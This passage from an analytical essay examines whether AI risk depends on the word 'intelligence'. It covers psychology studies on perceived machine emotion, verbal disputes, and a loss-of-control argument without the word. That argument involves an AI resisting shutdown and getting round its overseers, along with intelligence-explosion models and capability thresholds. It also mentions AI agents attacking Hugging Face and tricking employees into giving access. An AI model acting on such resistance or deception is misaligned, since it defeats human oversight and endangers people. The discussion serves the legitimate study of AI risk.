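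The studies don't show that the shift made anyone feel better. Participants rated how essential traits are to being human, and someone can decide that love is essential and still be just as afraid of losing her job. Santoro and Monin finished the studies before most people had heard of ChatGPT. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened.

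### When machines seem to feel

Kim and McGill studied what happens when the machine seems to have one of the distinctive traits. In the first of five preregistered experiments, 195 people watched a video of a robot called Atlas. Half saw it dance and half saw it do parkour, running and jumping over obstacles. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind than the others did.

Everyone then judged three plans for workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their every movement with a wristband. On a scale from 1 to 7, support averaged 3.04 among those who had seen the robot dance and 2.64 among the others. The difference is modest. If the scores follow bell curves, a random member of the first group would be more supportive than a random member of the second about 61 percent of the time.

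Kim and McGill explain the result by assimilation, in which thinking of an example before judging a whole category can pull the judgement towards that example. After thinking about a politician involved in a scandal, for instance, people trust politicians in general less. A robot that seems to have feelings gets closer to the category of human beings, but people still credit it with much less of a mind than a person, so it lowers their view of people in general.

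The table gives the main result of each experiment. "Dehumanisation" is the average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with statements that describe people as, for example, mechanical and cold, like a robot.

| People | What Kim and McGill measured | Emotionally skilled machine | Comparison machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 195 | Support for harsh working conditions (1–7) | 3.04 | 2.64 |
| 451 | Dehumanisation, ordinary robot | 3.32 | 2.99 |
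| 451 (same study) | Dehumanisation, robot with X-ray vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 651 | Dehumanisation | 3.12 | 2.86 |
| 280 | Chose an Amazon gift card after reading about harsh conditions in its warehouses | 65% | 52% |
| 331 | Gave a small bonus to support customer service workers' mental health | 37% | 50% |

In the experiment with 651 people, one group read about a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, another about a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, and a third about a simple program that summarises questionnaires. Only the therapist lowered people's view of others. The group that read about the diagnostic program scored 2.92, not clearly different from the 2.86 for the simple program. This suggests that a machine with advanced abilities but no emotional ones does not lower people's view of one another.

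Kim and McGill told some participants that Atlas could also see in infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, which made it much less like a person. In this group the effect reversed, and those who saw Atlas dance dehumanised others less than those who saw it do parkour. Presenting AI as a strange intelligence, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do, might therefore protect people's regard for one another better than presenting it as almost human.

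In the gift card experiment, participants also rated AI and a typical person on a scale from 0 (a pure object) to 100 (a mature human). One group read that AI had astonishing emotional skills, and the other read that it made many errors and couldn't really feel. The first group rated AI about 14 points higher and people about 6 points lower than the second group did. The gap between AI and people was thus about 20 points smaller, and more than a quarter of that difference came from the lower ratings of people.

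But without a neutral group, this experiment can't show whether the enthusiastic article lowered people's view of humanity, the sceptical one raised it, or both. The choices people made may also have other explanations. Someone who has just read an admiring article about AI may like a technology company more, and someone who hears that a virtual assistant now handles customers' feelings may think the human staff need less help.

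Kim and McGill checked whether feeling threatened explained their results. In the second experiment, they asked participants whether the robot "makes people like me less important", which is close to a definition of the fear of losing rank. Accounting for the answers didn't change the findings, so people can apparently come to think less of others without feeling demoted themselves.

All these effects followed a brief video or text, and they may fade quickly or build up as people use AI more. Little is known about how prolonged contact with AI changes people's view of other people, according to *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, the Oxford Internet Institute's description of a research project on this question.

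### When the machine acquires the new trait

People who base their sense of superiority on warmth have more to lose if machines become warm too. Suppose someone rates people 8 out of 10 for logic and 9 for warmth. The table shows people's average lead over machines, first with both traits weighted equally and then with warmth given 80 percent of the weight. The figures are invented.

| Machine's scores (logic, warmth) | Lead with equal weights | Lead with 80% on warmth |
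|---|---|---|
| Weak at both (4, 1) | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Good at logic (9, 1) | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Good at both (9, 8) | 0.0 | 0.6 |

When the machine becomes good at logic, the lead shrinks from 6 points to 3.5. Moving the weight to warmth brings it back to 6.2, about where it started. If the machine then becomes warm as well, the lead falls by 5.6 points to 0.6, whereas it would fall by 3.5 points for someone who had kept the weights equal. Santoro and Monin's participants did not think less of logic, but raising the importance of the other traits still reduces logic's share of the total.

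This has already begun to happen with empathy, since people rate AI replies as more compassionate than replies from trained volunteers. One response is to pick another trait, as people did after chess and Go. Santoro and Monin expect machines to share more and more of the traits that now seem distinctively human. They wonder whether people will keep finding new distinctions or get used to having a lot in common with machines.

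People can also fall back on feelings, rather than abilities, to distinguish themselves from machines. A machine may tell good jokes, but the list of distinctive traits also includes "feeling love", and no performance could prove that a machine feels it. Vallor takes a position of this kind, which may well be true and is more durable because no test score can refute it. But it doesn't help a carer whose employer is satisfied with a machine that sounds loving. It also depends on people remembering the difference between having feelings and seeming to have them, while Kim and McGill's participants responded to how the machines seemed.

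Levin's advice is more radical, because he wants people to stop needing a lead at all. Parents don't love a child less because the next one is cleverer. A person who valued herself in this way would have nothing to fear from a machine's scores, however high. Of the three comforts, this is the only one that doesn't depend on the limits of machines. It is also hard to achieve alone, because standing depends on what other people think. An employee may stop ranking himself against the software while his manager still does.

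Monin expects employers to value interpersonal skills more as AI spreads. Simmons suggests that teachers and carers may then get more respect and money, and lawyers less. This would be a real change in rank, and many people would welcome it. But Monin's forecast assumes that AI won't take over these skills. Employers also pay according to how hard a skill is to find, not how essential it is to being human.

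None of this evidence shows whether learning about pluralism makes people less afraid of AI. Santoro and Monin measured which traits people consider essential, and Kim and McGill measured how people regard and treat one another. To test pluralism, researchers could give one group an article about a single scale of intelligence, another an article about several intelligences, and a third the article about trees. They would need to measure fears of losing control, misuse, job loss and no longer being special separately, since an article might relieve one fear but not the others. A few weeks later, they could tell the second group that a machine had surpassed people on one of the intelligences in the article, then measure the fears again.

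## Whether the danger remains once the word is removed

A new definition of intelligence could make people feel better about machines without changing what the machines can do. To test whether it does more than reassure them, one can state the fear without the word "intelligence" and see what remains.

### Banning a word

The philosopher William James described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, so once they have distinguished the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

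Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, turns this into a test that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Look for a sentence without the word that the two sides still disagree about, and that would settle the original dispute, or part of it, if they came to agree.
3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was about more than a word, and they can argue about the sentence instead. If there isn't, the dispute was probably only verbal.

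Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer will still disagree without the word "murderer", for example about whether he cut his ex-wife's throat. But if the dispute is about whether Pluto is a planet, they may agree about everything else once they stop using the word "planet". The result can also depend on who is arguing. Chalmers thinks some philosophers who argue about free will really disagree about moral responsibility, while others only disagree about what to call "free".

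The test can fail if a language has too few words. If "good" were the only moral word, people who weren't allowed to use it couldn't state a real moral disagreement. This is hardly a problem for the word "intelligence", because English has many other words for what clever people and machines do.

If a machine has broken into a hospital's computers, the hospital has the same problem whether or not anyone calls the machine intelligent. But the word itself sometimes matters. Chalmers gives the examples of contracts, laws, and words such as "torture" that change how people feel about an act. "Intelligent" is partly a word of this kind. Someone who feels humbled because a machine is "more intelligent" than people may mind the label as much as anything the machine does, and a law against superintelligence would have to define the term.

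Chalmers is a pluralist about most philosophical terms. He expects any such word to be associated with several useful concepts, each suited to a different role, and thinks it matters little which of them the word names. A person can easily take this view of intelligence and still fear AI as much as before.

### When a new definition changes the subject

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap defended "explication", his term for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. His example was replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature", which a thermometer measures. He thought a good replacement is similar enough to the old concept to be used in its place, more precise, simple, and above all fruitful, meaning that it helps scientists formulate general laws.

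P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that offering a scientific concept instead of an everyday one doesn't solve philosophical problems about the everyday concept. He wrote that doing this is "to change the subject", and compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018) argues in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy* that people who quote only this phrase miss Strawson's reasons. Strawson thought everyday concepts serve many purposes and give rise to puzzles because of how we use them. A concept made for a narrower purpose may avoid the puzzles without solving them. To solve one, a philosopher has to show which step of the puzzling argument is wrong and why it seemed right.

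Anyone who answers a warning about AI with a definition still has to say which step in the warning is false. For example, someone who says that machines can't be superintelligent because they have no empathy has only explained how they use the word "superintelligent".

Sally Haslanger gives the best defence of redefinition in *Gender and Race* (2000), which distinguishes three ways to ask what something is. One can study the concept people already have, investigate what their word actually refers to, or ask what we need the concept for and which one would serve that purpose best. She takes the third approach to gender. She wants a concept that helps fight injustice, so she defines being a woman or a man by social position within a system of oppression, not by anatomy.

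Haslanger acknowledges the danger of answering "questions that weren't being asked". She thinks a theorist may keep the ordinary word if its central functions stay the same, for example if it still helps to explain the main things people used it to describe. She also sets a political condition, which depends on whether the aims are acceptable and on the change's effects, including unintended ones.

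A school that adopts a broader concept of intelligence could meet both conditions. It would still use the word to describe what children's minds are good at, and it has a decent aim, which is to take musicians as seriously as mathematicians. But people who warn about AI use the word to describe what a machine might be able to do, including against our wishes. If a machine that can empty every bank account in a country doesn't count as intelligent because it has never loved anyone, they can no longer use the word for that purpose, even though the new definition might be excellent for the school.

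### The argument for losing control, restated

Without the word "intelligence", the argument that people could lose control of AI goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system becomes good enough at planning, persuasion, hacking and research to get round the people who try to stop it.
2. Its goals are not reliably ours.
3. It can act, because it has access to computers, money or people who will do what it asks.
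4. Being stopped would prevent it from reaching its goals, so it has a reason to resist (this is instrumental convergence).
5. So people may be unable to stop it from causing serious harm.

The argument doesn't require the machine to be better than people at everything. A burglar has to be good enough to open the lock, and it makes no difference if he is a terrible cook. In symbols, let $D$ be the abilities needed for a certain kind of harm, $a_i$ the machine's level of ability $i$, and $t_i$ the level at which that ability becomes sufficient. The machine can cause the harm if

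$$a_i \ge t_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } D$$

Pareto superiority requires a comparison on every ability, but $D$ may contain only a few. The table uses invented scores to show why this matters.

| | Planning | Persuasion | Hacking | Research | Childcare | Handiwork | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level needed for harm | 6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | none | none | |
| Typical person | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5.7 |
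| Machine A | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5.2 |
| Machine B | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.3 |

Machine A has a lower average than a typical person and is very bad with children, yet it reaches all four levels needed for harm. Machine B is much better overall but can't hack well enough to cause harm. So someone could be right that A isn't smarter than people and still be in danger from it.

B isn't necessarily safe, because there may be other ways to cause the same harm. A very persuasive system might talk an employee into giving it a password. The levels of ability needed also depend on the defenders. A machine needs less hacking ability to break into a hospital that never updates its software than one with better security.

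Pluralism does not affect the second and third premises. A company can fail to give a machine the right goals, or connect it to too many things, whether intelligence is one capacity or eight. People dispute these premises on other grounds. Optimists expect developers to get better at shaping a system's goals and to keep dangerous systems away from anything they could damage. Gallow and Thorstad question how strong a machine's reason to resist would be, which is a dispute about its goals.

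Pluralism has some bearing on only the first premise. If abilities are separate, a machine's success in mathematics doesn't show that it can manipulate anyone or run a long operation without being caught, which is a good reason to test each ability. But the tests may show that machines have the dangerous abilities too. AI models have already out-persuaded expert debaters in typed conversations, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

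The method of elimination therefore gives different results for different pluralists. Kelly expects engineering compromises to prevent any one machine from being good at everything. Even without the word "intelligence", he has a real dispute with someone who expects a single system to be good at planning, persuasion, hacking and research. But a strict pluralist and a realist might agree about what a machine can do on every test, how it was built and what it is likely to do next, and disagree only about whether to add up the scores, which doesn't affect anyone's safety.

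### Whether an explosion needs one growing quantity

Good's intelligence explosion seems to depend much more on the word, because a series of ever more intelligent machines sounds as if some single quantity must keep increasing. In his 2010 paper on the singularity, Chalmers keeps his promise to restate the argument for readers who doubt that there is any such thing as intelligence. He needs three assumptions:

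1. There is an ability, $G$, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it still.
2. People can create systems with more of $G$ than they have themselves.
3. Some other ability that we care about, $H$, increases when $G$ increases enough.

If nothing gets in the way, $G$ grows explosively and $H$ grows with it. $G$ might be programming skill and $H$ some kind of reasoning. The argument therefore needs a growing quantity, but that quantity can be one specific skill, so the argument doesn't require ranking all minds on a single scale.

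Pluralists can accept this and still question the third assumption. Chalmers lists several abilities that people care about, including doing science, making weapons, taking over the world and being happy. Most of them don't amplify themselves, so they would explode only if they were linked to one that did. He finds such a link more plausible for science than for happiness. The link would have to exist in only one type of machine. It can also be indirect, since a machine that is bad at something might be very good at designing another machine that is good at it.

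Most of the problems are with the first assumption. Suppose each generation of machines is better than the last at designing its successor. The first improvement is 10 percent, and each later percentage gain is $r$ times the one before. If $r$ is 1, design ability reaches about 117 times its starting level after 50 generations. If $r$ is one half, the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, and ability never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Even if $r$ is 0.9, it levels off at about 2.65 times the starting level. The argument for an explosion therefore depends heavily on the percentage gains not shrinking for a long time.

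Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the gains from AI self-improvement would probably shrink. He doesn't rely on pluralism and grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument. His first reason is that a claim of such extraordinary growth in intelligence needs extraordinary evidence. His other reasons concern research, engineering and physics.

Good ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Drug companies produced more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Research on computer chips became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and labour into them.

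A single slow step can also hold everything up. If engineers could make nine tenths of a computation instantaneous but not the remaining tenth, the whole would run only ten times faster. New chips need mines, factories and electricity, which take time to expand, and transistors can't shrink for ever because they are already close to the size of atoms.

Thorstad also warns about extrapolating from growth curves. World population grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. In Nick Bostrom's model, a machine's intelligence follows a similar curve, doubling in 7.5 months and approaching infinity at 18 months.

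These are good reasons to doubt an indefinite intelligence explosion, but weaker reasons to doubt a short one. Chips kept improving for decades even as research on them became less productive. If machines do the research, better machines also mean more research effort, which might outpace the growing difficulty for a while. Thorstad notes that many models of an explosion already allow for diminishing productivity. Some of his evidence stops in 2022, so it can't show how much AI systems have since sped up work on their successors.

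His last reason concerns the scale of measurement, where pluralists have a real contribution to make. Thorstad cites research in which computing power grew exponentially while performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks improved at best linearly. But a straight line on one scale can be a steep curve on another. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected advantage by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent.

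Chalmers admits that changing the scale, for instance to a logarithmic one, can make an intelligence explosion disappear. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. A pluralist can reasonably object that we have no such idea for machines far beyond us. It would be better to measure something with natural units, such as the time a system needs to find a serious flaw in a bank's software. Whether that time falls from a month to an hour does not depend on the choice of scale.

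Thorstad also points out that Chalmers shifts between two meanings of "intelligence", general intelligence and design ability. Chalmers claims that more intelligent designers make proportionately better machines, and he supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. If the example is only about design ability, it fails for a different reason, because Turing's machines couldn't design much and it isn't obvious that his advantage over other people was small. Asking which ability Chalmers means each time reveals these problems, which are quite damaging to the example.

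However, the argument that humans could lose control of AI doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A system could reach the necessary skill in hacking and persuasion through ordinary progress by human engineers. An explosion would make the danger worse mainly by leaving people less time to notice what the system could do and prepare for it.

### Clever machines with stupid goals

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. They say we can expect a machine to escape our control only if we imagine it having *general* intelligence of the human kind, which includes thinking about which goals are worth having. But they find Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find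 good ways to reach whatever goals one has. If the two premises use different senses of the word, they can't be combined to support the conclusion.

Replacing "intelligence" in both premises with the same list of skills removes the equivocation, which would otherwise be a serious mistake. The first premise is then that a machine could be very good at planning, persuasion, hacking and research. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that being very good at these things is compatible with almost any goal.

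It remains unclear whether a machine could get very good at persuasion and long-term planning without also learning to question its goals, since both skills probably require some understanding of what people value and why. Thorstad mentions the idea that growing general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning, which would count against the orthogonality thesis if the machine also had suitable moral motivation.

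Reflecting on a goal can lead someone to give it up, but only if they already care about something that conflicts with it. A student can write an excellent essay on why stealing is wrong and still steal a bicycle. If a machine judged its goals by those same goals, it might reflect for a long time and change nothing. Philosophers who think that reason alone can move us to act morally will disagree, and banning the word "intelligence" doesn't settle the dispute.

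The orthogonality thesis is only that a very capable machine *could* have a terrible goal, not that it is likely to. People who fear losing control of AI need a further reason to think that developers will fail to give machines goals we can live with. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with merely instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Superintelligent companies and super-equipped machines

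Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, has proposed a different use of "superintelligence". The Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports a talk in which he said that it has existed for thousands of years, in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. All of these can do things that no individual can. His example was Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers who understood how their job fitted into the whole process became better at improving it.

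Bostrom defined "superintelligence" to exclude companies. To see whether he and Weyl disagree, one can use a method Chalmers recommends for such disputes and give each meaning its own name. Bostrom's single, vastly capable intellect becomes "superintelligence 1", and Weyl's capable group of people becomes "superintelligence 2". Bostrom accepts that companies can do more than individuals, so he can agree that superintelligence 2 already exists. Weyl's statement that superintelligence is already here is therefore not evidence about whether superintelligence 1 is coming or would be dangerous.

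Anyone who used the comparison of AI to corporations and religions as reassurance would be changing the subject, as Strawson feared. The comparison isn't very reassuring anyway, since corporations have poisoned rivers and religions have fought wars. Both have also depended on people, who can refuse to obey, talk to a newspaper or go on strike, and a company run entirely by machines wouldn't have that safeguard.

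Weyl offers the idea as a way to build better systems, not as reassurance. He thinks that engineers who picture AI as separate from people build systems that are dangerous because they get too little feedback, and not very useful because they don't fit into people's work. This claim doesn't depend on the word, and one could test it by comparing systems that work closely with people and systems that don't. Building better systems is also a legitimate purpose of the kind Haslanger has in mind. But feedback from people protects them only if they can tell what the system is doing and correct it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though they had human supervisors.

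Another proposal is to call advanced AI "super-equipped" instead of superintelligent. On this view, machines do the same sorts of thinking as people, with more memory, speed and copies, rather than thinking in ways that are closed to us. A crane similarly lifts things as people do, but with greater force. The real danger would then be ordinary error at enormous speed and scale, which engineers can study and prevent.

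Calling a machine "super-equipped" instead of "superintelligent" changes less than it seems to. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a program that works like a good engineer but 50 times faster. If the copies can divide the work perfectly, they do about 137 years of one engineer's work every day. Bostrom's definition requires performance far beyond ours but not a new kind of thinking, so a super-equipped machine could be superintelligent in his sense. Defending a computer network against it would be just as difficult under either name.

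The one real disagreement here is whether people could always understand what such a machine had done if it explained itself and they had enough time. Perhaps they could. But if a machine makes a plan in an hour that takes a team ten years to check, being able to understand it in principle is little help. The new name may still be useful if it makes people less fatalistic. Whether they *should* be less fatalistic depends on how well engineers can find and correct the errors, not on the name.

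### Danger, one ability at a time

AI developers already judge some dangers without deciding whether a machine is smarter than a person. They set capability thresholds, levels of a specific ability at which they commit to extra safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the next.

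Neither a strict pluralist nor a realist should object to such judgements. An evaluator can ask what damage Astra could do to a power station without knowing how well it would comfort a widow. A model can also be above a threshold in one field and below it in another, which a single score would hide.

The method has its own weaknesses. Developers choose the thresholds and often test their own models. Judging each ability separately can also miss dangerous combinations. A model that is only moderately good at hacking and at deceiving people might still break into a network by tricking an employee into giving it initial access. Testers would have to give it the whole task to detect this.

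Oldenburg and colleagues argue that realists and pluralists tend to look for different dangers. Realists worry most about a superintelligent agent, so they want rules based on what a system can do, international safety standards, and general ways to align AI with human values. Pluralists see many separate threats that need separate remedies. They favour rules based on how people use a system, more democratic participation in making those rules, and safety measures made for hospitals, schools or self-driving cars.

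This account plausibly explains how a concept can affect what people pay attention to, which matters when research money is limited. It doesn't show that either group has to ignore the dangers the other worries about, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers worry about both. They also raise an awkward question for pluralists: how could anyone tell that a machine was becoming dangerous if its abilities couldn't be assessed in terms that make sense to us?

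Capability thresholds measure abilities separately, as pluralists recommend, but apply to a model whatever people use it for, as realists prefer. Oldenburg and colleagues present the EU AI Act as an example of the pluralist approach because it classifies risks by use. But the act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and those are closer to the realist approach.

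There are good reasons to have rules about both how an AI system is used and what it is able to do. A program that decides who gets a bank loan can treat people unfairly without being able to hack anything, so a regulator has to look at how the bank uses it. But a model that can hack into a power station has that ability even when a school bought it to help with homework, and a regulator who looked only at its use would miss this.
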